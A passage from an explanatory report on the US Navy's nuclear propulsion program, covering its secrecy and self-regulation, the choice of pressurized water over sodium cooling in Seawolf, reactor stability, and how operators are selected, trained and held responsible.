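His third reason, that secrecy protects the Navy's freedom to visit foreign ports, is less convincing. Host governments admit the ships on the assurance that crews follow the same safe procedures as at home, and a government would normally want more information before relying on such an assurance. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which runs the reactors, also produces a separate monitoring report on three Japanese ports, *U.S. Navy Report of Environmental Monitoring in Sasebo, Yokosuka, and Nakagusuku Wan* (2026), which Japan's foreign ministry posts on its website. A host government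 can sample its own harbor for a large release, but it cannot inspect a submarine's valves or read its logs. During the *Houston* leak, Japan depended on the Navy even to learn which port calls were affected.

The program has also classified information with no military value. GAO's auditors read thousands of its classified documents and challenged the classification of 11. The program agreed to declassify six and relax the restrictions on two more. One improperly classified report described an employee's mild electric shock from a vending machine. The auditors attributed the overclassification to excessive caution rather than a cover-up, because unclassified files discussed asbestos problems, chemical spills and contamination. But they thought the secrecy had made the public more suspicious.

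None of this explains why the program should regulate itself. Secrecy justifies keeping plant details from the public, but the NRC's reviewers and GAO's auditors handled classified material without difficulty, and a permanent regulator could do the same.

The better argument for combining the roles is that it keeps expertise in one place. In 1991 the program had about 300 engineers reviewing designs and modifications, and an outside regulator would have had to hire many of the same people or make do with less knowledge. Engineers may also take more care when they know nobody else will catch their mistakes. The program has sometimes been stricter than outside regulators. It limited workers to 5 rem a year in 1967, while the NRC's equivalent limit for civil plants took full effect only in 1994.

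The objection is that the director has to deliver working ships and also decide whether they are safe. Finding a reactor dangerous would embarrass his own office and could keep much of the fleet in port. Congress accepted a similar objection for civilian nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its licensing work to the new NRC.

How much this conflict matters depends on the kind of failure. A melted core would be a disaster for the director as well as the public, and might close foreign ports to the whole fleet, so he has strong reasons to prevent one. He has much less reason to publicize a small leak that harmed nobody. The program's record fits this pattern fairly well. An independent body of cleared inspectors with the right to read ships' incident reports would make small problems harder to keep quiet, and would still leave design decisions to the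 engineers who know the plants best.

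## Why did the Navy choose pressurized water over liquid sodium?

Part of the American advantage over the Soviet navy may come from the design of the plants, and the largest design decision was which coolant to use to carry heat out of the reactor. The program tried two at full scale, pressurized water in *Nautilus* and liquid sodium in USS *Seawolf*, which joined the fleet in 1957. Both submarines worked. The Navy chose water because a small leak in the sodium plant could be dangerous and take months to repair, and because the sodium plant, once built, had little of the extra performance engineers had hoped for.

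### Two plants at once

Rickover's office first considered three coolants: water, liquid metal and gas. By the summer of 1950 it had shelved gas, and Westinghouse was developing the water-cooled plant while General Electric worked on the sodium-cooled one. Loewen (2012) reports in *The USS Seawolf Sodium-Cooled Reactor Submarine* that Rickover ordered three reactors of each type: one for a prototype on land, one for a submarine and a spare.

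The Navy chose pressurized water for its first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, because the water plant would be ready sooner than the sodium one. According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *S1G/S2G Liquid Sodium Reactor*, this was already clear in August 1950, when President Truman signed the bill authorizing the submarine. Loewen, who was then president of the American Nuclear Society and worked for a company developing a sodium reactor, says that Rickover at first leaned toward sodium because engineers knew more about liquid-metal reactors. This seems doubtful, because the experimental reactor that Loewen cites, EBR-I in Idaho, first made electricity in December 1951, more than a year after the Navy had picked water for *Nautilus*.

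Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, told Congress that the program used water because industry had long experience with it and knew its properties. That was only partly true in the late 1940s. When his staff reviewed the existing research, they were surprised at how little anyone knew about how hot water corrodes stainless steel, or how deposits in the water could carry radioactivity around a plant. Much of the program's early research consisted of basic measurements like those engineering students make in college, and it took years of work to make water a dependable reactor coolant.

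### The attractions and hazards of sodium

Water at 300°C boils unless the pressure is above about 85 atmospheres, so a water reactor needs a thick, heavy pressure vessel and strong pipes. Sodium stays liquid up to about 880°C at ordinary pressure. A sodium plant can therefore run hotter in lighter equipment, and hotter coolant makes hotter steam, which a turbine can use more efficiently. The most that any heat engine can achieve is

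efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. As an illustration, suppose that seawater keeps the cold side at 30°C. The limit is then 42% for steam at 250°C and 55% for steam at 400°C. Real turbines do much worse than this, but they also gain from hotter steam, and a more efficient submarine travels farther on the same fuel.

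Sodium also conducts heat very well. Because it conducts electricity, a magnetic field can push it through a pipe. Electromagnetic pumps have no moving parts, so engineers can seal them completely against leaks. Davis (2017) says in *Seawolf Tries Sodium* that these pumps needed a quarter as much power as the water plant's pumps.

One disadvantage of the sodium plant was that it needed more of the scarce enriched uranium than the water plant for a comparable output. Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones, and sodium does little to slow them. According to the Historical Association's account, this inefficiency offset the gain from hotter steam.

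The greater worry was safety. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, giving off heat and hydrogen. In a steam plant, only the thin metal tubes of the steam generator separate the two, because heat must pass from the sodium to the water. Engineers at General Electric's Knolls laboratory gave these tubes two walls and put mercury between them. A crack in either wall could then be detected, because mercury would leak into the sodium or steam would leak into the mercury.

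Sodium also freezes at about 98°C, so a ship needs heaters to keep it liquid whenever the reactor is off. The Soviet navy had a similar problem with its Alfa-class submarines, which used a mixture of lead and bismuth as coolant. Loewen describes them as among the fastest submarines ever built, but they depended on their bases for heat in port. As military budgets shrank toward the end of the Cold War, the bases stopped supplying heat and the coolant froze solid around the fuel.

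### How radioactivity delays repairs

Any coolant becomes radioactive as it passes through a reactor, and a crew cannot work beside the pipes until most of that radioactivity has died away. How long this takes depends on the half-life, the time it takes half of the radioactive atoms to decay. After ten half-lives, about a thousandth of them are left.

In sodium, neutrons produce sodium-24, which has a half-life of 15 hours, so a thousandfold drop in its radioactivity takes just over six days. In water, most of the radioactivity during operation comes from nitrogen-16, which neutrons make from oxygen. Its half-life is seven seconds, so the same drop takes about 70 seconds. Some longer-lived material, mainly cobalt-60, remains in a water plant, but the intense radiation from the water itself is gone almost at once.

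Sodium was also far more radioactive than water at shutdown. Davis quotes Rickover telling Congress in 1957 that sodium becomes 30,000 times as radioactive as water. A reduction of that size takes about 15 half-lives, so on Rickover's figure sodium would need more than nine days after a shutdown to become as radioactive as the water in a *running* plant. *Seawolf* had only one reactor, so waiting that long to fix a valve would hardly be practical in wartime.

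This problem may never have arisen at sea. According to Davis, nobody entered *Seawolf*'s reactor compartment during about two years of operation on sodium. That may mean the sodium loops were reliable enough not to need repairs, but two years is a short trial for a plant that would have had to last the life of a fleet.

### Why a water reactor is stable

Engineers describe the state of a chain reaction with a number called reactivity. When reactivity is zero, each fission leads on average to one more, and power holds steady. Power rises when reactivity is above zero and falls when it is below.

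In a pressurized-water reactor, the water slows the neutrons as well as carrying away the heat. Warmer water expands, which leaves fewer water molecules between the pieces of fuel. Fewer neutrons slow down, more of them escape from the core, and reactivity drops. For small changes,

change in reactivity = temperature coefficient × change in temperature

and designers choose the spacing of fuel and water so that the coefficient is negative during normal operation.

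To see why this helps, suppose a submarine is running at half power when the captain orders more speed. The coefficient in this example is −0.0002 per °C, and all the numbers are illustrative rather than from a naval plant.

1. The crew opens the throttle, and the turbines draw more steam.
2. Pressure falls in the steam generators. The water there boils faster and takes more heat out of the primary coolant.
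3. The primary coolant returns to the reactor cooler than before, and its average temperature falls by 4°C.
4. Reactivity changes by −0.0002 × −4, or +0.0008, so the reactor's power starts to rise. Some neutrons emerge seconds after the fission that produced them, which keeps a small rise like this gradual.
5. The extra power warms the coolant. When its average temperature is back to the original value, reactivity is zero again and the power stops rising.

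| | Reactor power | Water entering core | Water leaving core | Average | Reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 250°C | 270°C | 260°C | 0 |
| Soon after the throttle opens | 50% | 246°C | 266°C | 256°C | +0.0008 |
| New steady state | 75% | 245°C | 275°C | 260°C | 0 |

The reactor now produces 50 percent more power, without anyone moving a control rod. If the crew closes the throttle, the coolant warms and the power falls. Overheating also tends to reduce the power, which gives operators time to think.

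The feedback cannot stop the heat that fission products give off after shutdown, so the plant still needs cooling. It also makes very cold water dangerous. With the coefficient used here, a sudden drop of 30°C would add 0.006 to the reactivity, close to the value of about 0.0065 at which a uranium reactor can run away in a fraction of a second. Operators therefore have to take care when starting an idle pump that might push cold water into the core.

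Sodium reactors can be stable too, though their feedback comes mostly from the fuel and metal structure expanding as they warm. Rickover did not cite instability as a reason for abandoning sodium.

### What happened to *Seawolf*

General Electric's sodium prototype stood at West Milton, New York, inside a steel containment sphere 225 feet across. According to *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990), the reactor first went critical on March 20, 1955, almost two years after the water prototype in Idaho. In June it ran at full power for the equivalent of more than 2,000 miles, matching the Idaho plant's simulated Atlantic crossing.

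In July the engineers found traces of mercury in the sodium, which meant a steam generator was leaking. By the end of the summer the superheaters, which heat the steam further after the water has boiled, were leaking as well. The prototype could not run with both halves of its steam plant again until January 1956.

The shipyard had launched *Seawolf* the same month the mercury appeared, and the schedule left no time to install different equipment before her first trials. Her plant ran well at low power in the early summer of 1956. In August the crew took it to full power at the dock, and it sprang a leak. Rickover told Congress that finding and fixing this small leak took three months of work around the clock.

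By this time a sodium-potassium alloy had replaced the mercury between the tube walls. The alloy was meant to reveal leaks, but some of it escaped and helped cause new ones by worsening corrosion in the steam plant, which cracked two steam pipes and a superheater. In his 1979 testimony, Rickover gave a general warning that fits this case, though he did not mention *Seawolf*. He said that if a basic design lacks margin, engineers add complications to make up for it, and these make the plant less reliable.

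The crew got to sea by plugging some of the tubes and bypassing the superheaters. Loewen puts the remaining power at 80% of the design figure. Rickover told Congress that the ship could still make about 90% of her intended speed. The two figures are consistent, because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of her speed, so 80% power gives about 93% speed.

In November 1956, before *Seawolf* had been to sea, Rickover told the Atomic Energy Commission that he would replace its reactor with a water-cooled one. He called sodium plants "expensive to build, complex to operate", slow to repair and prone to long shutdowns after even minor faults. The following spring, he told Congress that sodium might suit power stations on land but was "too dangerous for a ship".

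*Seawolf* still performed quite well after the decision to replace her reactor. In 1958 she spent 60 days submerged and covered more than 13,700 nautical miles. She had traveled 71,611 miles on sodium power when the shipyard began converting her that December. The original design had left enough space in the reactor compartment for a modified water plant, and she rejoined the fleet in September 1960.

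This may not have been a good test of sodium. Loewen argues that the ship's real weakness was the stainless steel in the superheaters, and that the planners had missed Navy research showing that sodium damaged it. If so, better steel might have prevented some of the trouble. The Knolls laboratory was also less suited to the job than Bettis. General Electric had set it up for general nuclear research, and Rickover complained for years that it had too few engineers. The two submarines therefore differed in the organizations that developed their reactors as well as in their coolants.

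Still, better steel and a better laboratory would not have changed sodium's half-life or its reaction with water. By late 1956 *Nautilus* had been running successfully for nearly two years, so the Navy had little to gain from another expensive attempt at a sodium plant. If the water plant on *Nautilus* had failed, the program would have had to solve the sodium leaks.

Duncan defends the choice partly by pointing out that other navies and most civil power programs also use pressurized water, but this evidence is weakened because they did not all choose independently. Rickover's program built the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in 1957 and gave American industry a working example of a water reactor. Engineers elsewhere continued to build liquid-metal reactors, including civil sodium-cooled plants.

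### "Paper" reactors and real ones

Rickover had described this kind of disappointment before it happened to *Seawolf*. *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (Rickover, 1953), an editorial for a classified technical journal, contrasted "academic" reactors with practical ones. The academic reactor is still being studied. It is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build, uses mostly off-the-shelf parts, and will serve almost any purpose. The practical reactor is under construction and behind schedule. It is large, heavy, complicated and very expensive, and it needs an immense amount of work on apparently trivial items, especially corrosion.

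He gave the example of a typical paper design that called for uranium rods that would each yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton in water at 600°F (316°C). In practice, no such rod had yielded more than 4,000. Eight years of research had not produced a really satisfactory metal covering for uranium in water even at 200°F, and bare uranium reacts violently with water at 600°F.

The editorial is dated June 5, 1953, five days after Rickover's water prototype first produced useful power. He argued that the people who decide which reactors to fund usually know little about reactor engineering and hear mostly from designers who have never had to make a reactor work. The builder of a real reactor "wears the mistake around his neck", while a designer working on paper can erase it.

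The sodium plant fits his description closely. On paper, it was more efficient than the water plant and ran at low pressure, but when built it was two years behind, short of power and had problems with corroded metal. Loewen quotes Rickover's preface to a handbook on liquid metals, in which Rickover reported that applications of "good design practice" had "proved dead wrong" when engineers tested them.

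The argument also suited Rickover, because it favors whoever already has a reactor under construction, and he was one of very few people who did. It has also been a poor guide to what is ultimately possible. According to a note by the editor who posted the memo online, modern reactors get more than 60,000 megawatt-days per ton from their fuel, six times the figure that Rickover treated as fanciful. The memo gives a good reason to distrust cost and schedule estimates for untried designs, but a much weaker reason to stop working on them.

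The Navy tried sodium at sea, but it never sent a gas-cooled or organic-cooled reactor there. It rejected both types on the basis of studies and experiments, some of them by other organizations. Duncan reports that the program rejected gas cooling because the fuel would have had to be impossibly free of defects, and organic liquids because radiation turned them into a tar that fouled the plant.

### Testing whole plants on land

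Reactor developers normally tested an idea in a laboratory, then tried the fuel and components in a reduced-scale prototype, then built a demonstration plant, and built a full-sized plant only after that succeeded. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, Rickover skipped most of these steps to save time and went straight to a full-sized prototype.

This was bolder than his reputation suggests, but a full-sized prototype improves safety because engineers can put it through the sudden power changes a ship will meet and find faults before a crew depends on the design. At the Idaho prototype, engineers raised the power in steps of 5% and analyzed the plant's condition after each one. Radiation levels were well below what they had calculated. In the 100-hour run that followed in June 1953, all the problems were in instruments and machinery outside the reactor.

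The sodium prototype completed a similar run in June 1955 and was leaking within weeks. A few days at full power can expose a bad pump or an overheated core, but corrosion takes longer to appear, and finding it does little good if the ship is nearly finished. *Seawolf*'s keel had been down for 18 months before her prototype first went critical, so the engineers learned about the prototype's leaks too late to prevent leaks in the ship.

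In 1979 Rickover listed a land prototype "of the same design as the shipboard plant" among the program's principles, but the program did not always build one. Duncan lists nine prototype plants that started up between 1953 and 1978, but none for the S5W, the reactor that went into nearly 100 submarines, or for the S6G in the *Los Angeles* class. The program also built no dedicated prototype for the smaller reactors of the *Skate* class, its first submarines after *Seawolf*. Engineers planned to test a complete core for those reactors in the existing Idaho plant, and worked out the layout with a full-sized wooden model. The program seems to have built new prototypes for large design changes and relied on older ones for smaller steps.

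Natural circulation, which moves the coolant without pumps, was a large enough change to need its own prototype. INL's *Proving the Principle* describes a plant that started up in 1965 inside a section of hull floating in a basin. Machinery rocked the hull to imitate the sea, because tilting could disturb a flow that depends on warm water rising. The submarine *Narwhal* then used natural circulation, with pumps for high speed. The fleet's operators also trained on the prototypes.

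### Margins, materials and simple controls

Rickover explained in testimony how the program tried to leave room for error. Its designers planned for the worst conditions they thought credible, rather than the likely ones a statistical approach would have used. They duplicated equipment so that one failure would neither damage the reactor nor shut it down. Krahn gives an example from the program's engineering school, where students had to design a core that would shut down safely even if one control rod stuck in the raised position. The remaining rods had to absorb enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction.

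Such margins add weight, and people often pressed Rickover to trim them. He replied that removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would make the ship only 2% lighter but would raise the crew's radiation exposure tenfold.

He also preferred simple systems that operators controlled directly, with as little automatic control as possible. An automatic system can react faster than a person, but direct control makes more sense in a plant with strong negative feedback, where the physics makes the first correction and the operator has time to decide on the next. Direct control also demands a great deal from the operators.

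The fuel had to survive for years with little attention, in a ship that might be attacked. INL notes that the Atomic Energy Commission relied partly on building its reactors far from towns for safety, but a submarine's crew could not escape from a reactor accident. The program therefore concentrated on preventing accidents and set very high standards for the fuel and everything around it.

Rickover told Congress that he chose materials with a record of use in similar conditions, but the core of the first water plant depended on zirconium, which almost nobody had used. He wanted it because it absorbs few neutrons, which saves uranium. In 1948 the only American company selling high-purity zirconium bars produced about 86 pounds, at prices of up to $235 a pound. The program had to learn how to make the metal in quantity and stop it corroding. The program accepted a new material where the benefit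 was large and the results could be tested thoroughly.

By 1982 the program's written principles included not committing ships and crews to "highly developmental and untried systems". That rule was much easier to follow once the Navy had a working plant. *Seawolf*, with about 100 people aboard, would have broken it, and *Nautilus* arguably would have too.

After that, most of the progress came from improving water reactors. *Nautilus* went 62,000 miles on her first core, which cost $4 million, and 140,000 on her third, which cost about $3 million. The U.S. Department of Energy says the reactor in a *Virginia*-class submarine should last the ship's planned 33-year life without refueling. But critics have accused the program of keeping pressurized water too long and blocking lighter and cheaper reactors.

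## How are people selected, trained and held responsible?

Naval reactors rely on direct control by their operators, many of whom are barely out of school. Derek Meier, a former Navy operator who failed high school chemistry, writes in Power Magazine's *Principles-Based Operations* that the Navy certifies recruits like him to run a reactor in under two years. The program selects operators carefully, trains them for about a year before they join a nuclear ship, and keeps examining them afterward. Headquarters engineers go through a similar process, and each is held responsible by name for the decisions he or she signs.

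### From the interview to command

An officer's career in the program starts with interviews in Washington. Candidates come from the Naval Academy or civilian colleges and must have taken courses in mathematics and science. Krahn describes three interviews with senior staff, mostly on technical subjects, followed by one with the director, who decides. The interviewers have no set questions and might ask a candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics, then ask about hobbies or world affairs. They care most about intelligence, forcefulness and common sense.

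Rickover interviewed every officer until the end of his career, according to Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. About 7,000 officers had gone through the training by 1979, or roughly 250 a year since it began. He was therefore interviewing about one successful candidate every working day, as well as those he turned down.

Senior naval officers kept asking Rickover to replace the interviews with academic standards. He gave Congress two reasons for refusing. The first was that college grades had lost much of their meaning, and an interview could identify people with good grades who would fail the course. The second was that some people could pass the course and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea. Both reasons are plausible but hard to test. About 12% of officers still failed academically during the year of training, and nobody knows how many of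 the people he rejected would have done well.

Submarine officers begin their training straight away. Officers bound for nuclear surface ships usually spend 19 to 21 months in a conventional ship first, according to the U.S. Navy's *BUPERSINST 1540.41*, a personnel instruction. Both groups take a 24-week graduate-level course in subjects such as reactor physics, heat transfer and chemistry at Nuclear Power School in Charleston, South Carolina. In Rickover's day the course had about 700 hours of classes and an exam about every ten days, with no multiple-choice questions. Students with below-average grades had to sign in whenever they studied, so that advisers could compare their hours with their results.

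Students spend the next 24 weeks at a working reactor, either the land prototype in New York State or a moored training ship, a retired submarine kept at a pier in Charleston. Rickover's 1979 testimony has the most detailed account of this stage. Students then traced about 60 systems through the hull by hand and had to sketch them from memory. Each student collected about a thousand signatures from instructors, some embossed to prevent improper signing. At one prototype, officers spent 70% of their training watches at stations other than their own, including those of the enlisted sailors they would later supervise.

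At the end of training, a board of three watched the officer run the plant, and a board of four questioned him for two or three hours. Any member of either board could fail him. He also had to pass an eight-hour written examination. Qualifying meant that the plant's manager was willing to take responsibility for the reactor's safety while the officer operated it.

Rickover would not train beginners on simulators because he thought the beginners would learn to expect that mistakes had no consequences. The program has since relaxed this rule. The U.S. Department of Energy says that the program now supplements its training with simulators, including replicas of submarine engine rooms, but that everyone must still qualify on a real reactor before going to sea.

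Officers must qualify again on their first nuclear ship, which took three to six months in 1979. To become the ship's engineer officer, who runs the engineering department, they must pass written and oral examinations at headquarters. Before taking command, they return for a three-month course taught by the program's senior engineers, with harder examinations. The director decides who passes. Officers who miss the time limits for these steps leave the program permanently.

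Few organizations expect so much technical knowledge from their top managers. Krahn explains that in an emergency the captain has to make the right decision immediately, and that experience alone may not be enough.

### The enlisted route

Most operators are enlisted sailors, who take a parallel route.

| Stage | Officers | Enlisted sailors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | College degree and interviews, the last with the director | High school diploma and aptitude tests |
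| Preparation | College courses in mathematics and science | Recruit training, then a technical school with a preparatory mathematics course |
| Nuclear Power School (24 weeks) | Graduate level | First-year college level |
| Working reactor (24 weeks) | Qualify to supervise the whole plant | Qualify at the stations for their own specialty |
| First nuclear ship | Qualify again as supervisor | Qualify again at each station |
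| Later steps | Engineer's examination, then the course for future captains | More demanding stations, up to senior enlisted supervisor |

In 1979, applicants needed at least a C in a year of algebra. The program also looked at their character, and frequent traffic violations could keep someone out. About 20% of those admitted still failed academically and moved to engineering jobs on conventional ships, for which their earlier schooling had prepared them.

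The program had trained more than 158,000 operators, including officers and civilians, by the end of 2024, so it cannot depend on a few exceptional ones.

### Following a procedure and understanding it

Operators have to follow detailed written procedures exactly. Because they might do this without thinking, instructors also make them explain the purpose of each step.

Rickover gave the example of a student learning to start a pump. Before touching anything, the student shows the instructor the procedure and talks through it. The instructor asks what each step is for, what would happen if the student left it out, and what else in the plant it would affect. The student then starts the pump, with the instructor ready to step in.

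The Navy's procedures are secret, but an invented example shows why these questions matter. Suppose the pump serves a coolant loop that has sat idle and gone cold, and one step is to check the loop's temperature. If the temperature gauge is broken, a student who has only memorized the steps may see the check as a formality and be tempted to carry on without it. A student who understands the plant will know that the crew can't do without this reading, because a slug of cold water in the core can be dangerous.

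Operators may not improvise, even when they understand the procedure. Admiral Frank Bowman, who directed the program from 1996 to 2004, said that if conditions did not match the procedure, people had to stop work and rewrite it. NASA (2003) quoted him in a comparison of its own safety practices with the Navy's.

That rule is easier to follow in a shipyard than in a submarine under attack. Krahn says that ships could telephone headquarters for technical advice from as far away as Guam, and that headquarters confirmed any approval in writing within 24 hours. A submarine keeping radio silence cannot call, so its officers need to know the plant's true limits, because they may have to use some of its safety margin in an extreme situation.

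### Drills and examinations at sea

Operators forget skills they do not use, and emergencies are rare on a well-run reactor, so crews rehearse "casualties", the Navy's word for equipment failures and accidents. When NASA made its comparison, all operators on most ships also took a written exam at least once a month, and operators had to requalify every two years. The captain, executive officer and engineer were exempt from requalifying, but they oversaw the training and taught many of the sessions.

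About once a year, a team from outside the ship tests the whole crew in an Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination. The examiners, usually four to seven officers led by one or two former captains, spend two or three days aboard. They give the engineering department written tests, read its records, interview some of its members and watch the crew respond to simulated emergencies. *Truman Completes Reactor Safeguard Examination* (Pacheco, 2015) describes an examination aboard the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*, whose inspectors included two former submarine captains.

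The examining board reports both to the ship's superiors in the fleet and to Naval Reactors, whose director sets the board's standards. A captain therefore can't grade his own crew, but the examiners come from the same small profession and apply the program's own rules.

Crews take the examination seriously. In *SSN-680 Timeline*, a submarine's captain recalls sailing from Hong Kong to Pearl Harbor for an examination in early 1979, slowly enough to run drills every day. He thought his crew was ready, but the squadron staff who had come aboard to help were less confident. He found that the standards had changed a lot since his last examination, which suggests that crews could not simply rehearse the old test.

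A scheduled examination measures a crew at its best. A submariner writing for the Naval Submarine League accepted the need for inspections but warned that a war would not follow the format that ships prepare for. A reactor accident would not follow it either. Examiners can establish that a crew handles familiar failures well, but they have to guess from that how it would handle a new one.

### One responsible person

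Rickover believed that responsibility could belong only to an individual. "You may delegate it, but it is still with you," he wrote, in a passage that the program still reprints. He argued that if nobody could name the person responsible when something went wrong, nobody had ever really been responsible. He told Congress that the usual government arrangement reminded him of a cartoon of corrupt New York politicians in a circle, each pointing at the next man.

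In September 1979, six months after the Three Mile Island accident, he set out nine principles in a new magazine for federal managers. He said he wrote the article reluctantly, because he doubted that anyone could learn management by reading about it. In summary, the principles were:

1. Ownership: treat the job as yours indefinitely, not as a step toward the next one.
2. Responsibility: make one identifiable person answer for the whole effort.
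3. Attention to detail: if the boss ignores details, everyone else will too.
4. Priorities: decide what matters most, or trivia will fill the day.
5. Knowing what is going on: get regular reports directly from key people, in plain English.
6. Hard work: set the example yourself.
7. Checking up: have an independent source check even a dedicated person's work.
8. Formality: put decisions in writing, so that people can later find out the reasons for them.
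9. Facing the facts: make the changes the evidence requires, despite the cost and delay.

Hardly any manager would object to most of these elements. Rickover believed that no single element of his program would work without the others. He recalled that an admiral whose conventional ships had serious engineering problems asked for a copy of one of the program's procedures, but the procedure did not solve the problems.

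The first principle conflicted with normal Navy practice, which moved engineering officers to a new post every three or four years. Krahn says Rickover thought this was too little time to master a nuclear assignment. Rickover won extensions for his officers, but these ruined their chances of promotion, so they had to choose between leaving the program and resigning from the Navy to stay on as civilians. By 1979 about a quarter of his headquarters engineers had been in the program for more than 20 years. Long tenure gives engineers a strong reason to get a design right, because they expect to still be there when the parts wear out.

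Headquarters engineers also had to earn their authority. They went through the interviews, a reactor engineering school at the Bettis laboratory, and a first trial tour of two to five years. The best then received "signature authority", the right to approve proposals on the program's behalf. It had several levels, depending on how important the decisions were.

### Reports, records and dissent

One person can answer for a large program only if he knows what is happening in it. Rickover distrusted computerized management systems and relied on letters. Key people at the prototypes wrote to him every week about the problems they had found and what they were doing about them. In 2003 the captains of nuclear ships still wrote to the director every three months, or every month while their ships were in maintenance. About 40 people reported directly to him.

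These letters keep middle managers from softening bad news on its way up. Several people at the same site write separately, so anyone who leaves out a problem risks someone else reporting it. The system takes a lot of the director's time. Rickover admitted that keeping informed involved "constant drudgery", and thought this was why most managers avoided it.

Technical decisions also go through letters. As NASA described the process in 2003, it worked like this:

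1. A laboratory sent headquarters a written recommendation, without first finding out what headquarters wanted to hear. It had to include any dissenting opinions and explain why the laboratory had not followed them.
2. The responsible engineer at headquarters wrote a reply and circulated it to colleagues in every specialty it affected. The director got a copy on pink paper at the same time and could put the letter on hold.
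3. Each reviewer considered whether the action was right for his or her own specialty, and also whether it was sound overall.
4. If the engineers and their section heads could not agree, those who objected wrote a dissent. The director then discussed it with them and either decided the matter or asked for more study.

No one could authorize an action by email, and engineers had to document any official business they did by telephone. The program also encouraged "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for technical choices. These are valuable because the ships last for decades, and an engineer can learn what an odd-looking requirement was for before removing it.

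Rickover wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for views they opposed, and to do it on paper, where weak reasoning is easier to see. Bowman said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. From 1996 the Knolls laboratory ran a seminar on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to teach managers to seek out minority opinions. More than 5,000 people in the program had taken it by mid-2003.

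All this makes dissent easier, but it is hard to tell how well it works. The best evidence would be how often a written dissent changed the director's mind and what happened to the dissenters' careers, but no such figures seem to be public. The description also comes partly from the program itself, since one of its senior officials helped check NASA's account.

### Safety as every engineer's job

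In 2003, the safety section at Naval Reactors was one of about 25 sections at headquarters. It carried out safety analyses and reviewed other engineers' proposals, but it had no special veto, unlike safety departments in many organizations, which can block a dangerous decision. If it disagreed with another section, the dispute went up to the director like any other. The engineer who had written the proposal was still responsible for its safety, whoever else had agreed to it.

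Naval Reactors reasons that engineers may stop looking for hazards if they think a separate office will find them. *Technical Culture & Safety* (Mosquera, 2004), a presentation from the program, states the rule that safety must not be mainly the responsibility of an oversight group.

Under this arrangement, engineers who have to deliver a working pump on time may talk themselves into accepting a risk. A specialist with nothing to deliver can be more objective, and the program partly recognizes this by giving the head of its safety section no equipment to manage. But that person has no veto and can only persuade. NASA admired the system, yet one option it drew from the comparison was to strengthen its own independent safety organizations. Leaving safety to the engineers is much less risky when they are highly trained and the director understands the technology well enough to judge their disputes.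 An organization without those advantages would probably be better off giving its safety office a veto.

### Does individual responsibility encourage people to hide errors?

Naming one responsible person is meant to stop people from relying on others to be careful. Suppose reviewers make mistakes independently, and one who feels fully responsible catches a certain flaw 80% of the time, while one who expects others to catch it does so 40% of the time. Three relaxed reviewers would all miss the flaw about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), slightly more often than one careful reviewer, who would miss it 20% of the time. Three careful reviewers would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

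The program tries to get several reviewers who are all careful. Mosquera's presentation said that it must be possible to point to the one person responsible and that everyone must feel responsible for the whole, two demands that seem to conflict. Given these numbers, combining them makes sense, but it is difficult because people who see another engineer's name on a letter may well relax.

The drawback is that a person who answers by name has more to lose by admitting a mistake. For someone who considers only his own interests, hiding an error pays when

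*p* × *c* < *a*

where *a* is the cost of admitting it, *c* is the cost of being caught hiding it, and *p* is the chance of being caught. If being caught is ten times as costly as confessing, hiding pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%.

The program tries to influence all three quantities. Separate letters, inspections and crewmates on the same watch make it more likely that someone will discover a hidden error. Meier recalls that a lack of integrity was the fastest way out of the program, so the penalty for hiding an error is severe. To make mistakes easier to admit, the people involved in a problem meet soon afterward for a "critique", which is supposed to establish the facts without assigning blame. For the most significant problems, senior managers usually hold a second meeting to work out the causes and long-term remedies.

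Crews also have to report very small problems, which makes reporting routine. One lesson for future captains covers huge amounts of radioactivity and the next covers amounts a million million million times smaller, to teach that small problems grow if ignored. The 12,000 incident reports from the prototypes suggest that staff there reported many minor errors.

Errors that nobody else saw are the hardest to get people to report, because the chance of being caught is close to zero and even a mild penalty can make hiding them worthwhile. The penalty may not feel mild to an ambitious officer, because captains must report serious problems to the director, who also decides which officers may become engineers and captains. Even if nobody is blamed in the critique, the director will still remember who was in charge.

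According to Meier, a former operator, Navy leaders concluded after a series of integrity violations that the way they enforced a zero-defect standard had led to "normalized deviance", in which people come to see breaking a rule as acceptable. Part of the problem was that some expectations were unrealistic. The Navy then wrote a new definition of integrity, which Meier takes to mean that managers must make sure their demands are reasonable. This is one person's account, but it fits with the cases in which the Navy has caught nuclear-trained sailors cheating on examinations.

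Individuals can be held responsible without being punished for every mistake. Rickover told Congress that mistakes were inevitable, and his doctrine requires only that somebody answer for a problem and fix it. Sailors will believe this only if they see people admit errors and keep their careers.

Under this doctrine, the director hears every unresolved dissent and makes the final decision, but nobody inside the program checks him in the same way. Rickover's ninth principle, facing the facts, therefore depends on the director's self-discipline. Rickover compared facing the facts to being willing to kill one's own child. He did give up the sodium reactor in *Seawolf*, but by then he had a water-cooled reactor that worked.

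## How does the program control its laboratories, suppliers and shipyards?

The director's decisions only matter if the ship matches what he approved, but private companies make the reactor components and build the ships. These companies know far more about their work than a customer can. For example, a customer cannot see a flaw inside a finished weld without special equipment. A company working for a fixed price also keeps whatever it saves by skipping a step, and any harm may not appear until years after the Navy has paid.

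According to Duncan, Rickover at first thought he could rely on industry's existing standards, but found that companies treated standards as goals and procedures as useful guides. In a 1962 speech that Time reported, he complained that less than 10% of conventional components, such as steam generators, had arrived on time in recent years, and that more than half needed further work to meet the contract. He responded by having people who did not profit from the work check it at several stages.

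### A buyer who can judge the work

At headquarters, each technical section handled everything about its own equipment, including orders, cost estimates, delivery dates and contract terms. The engineer who judged a pump's design therefore also knew what the contract required of its maker. A separate group of supply officers and civilians gave Rickover a second opinion on money and contracts.

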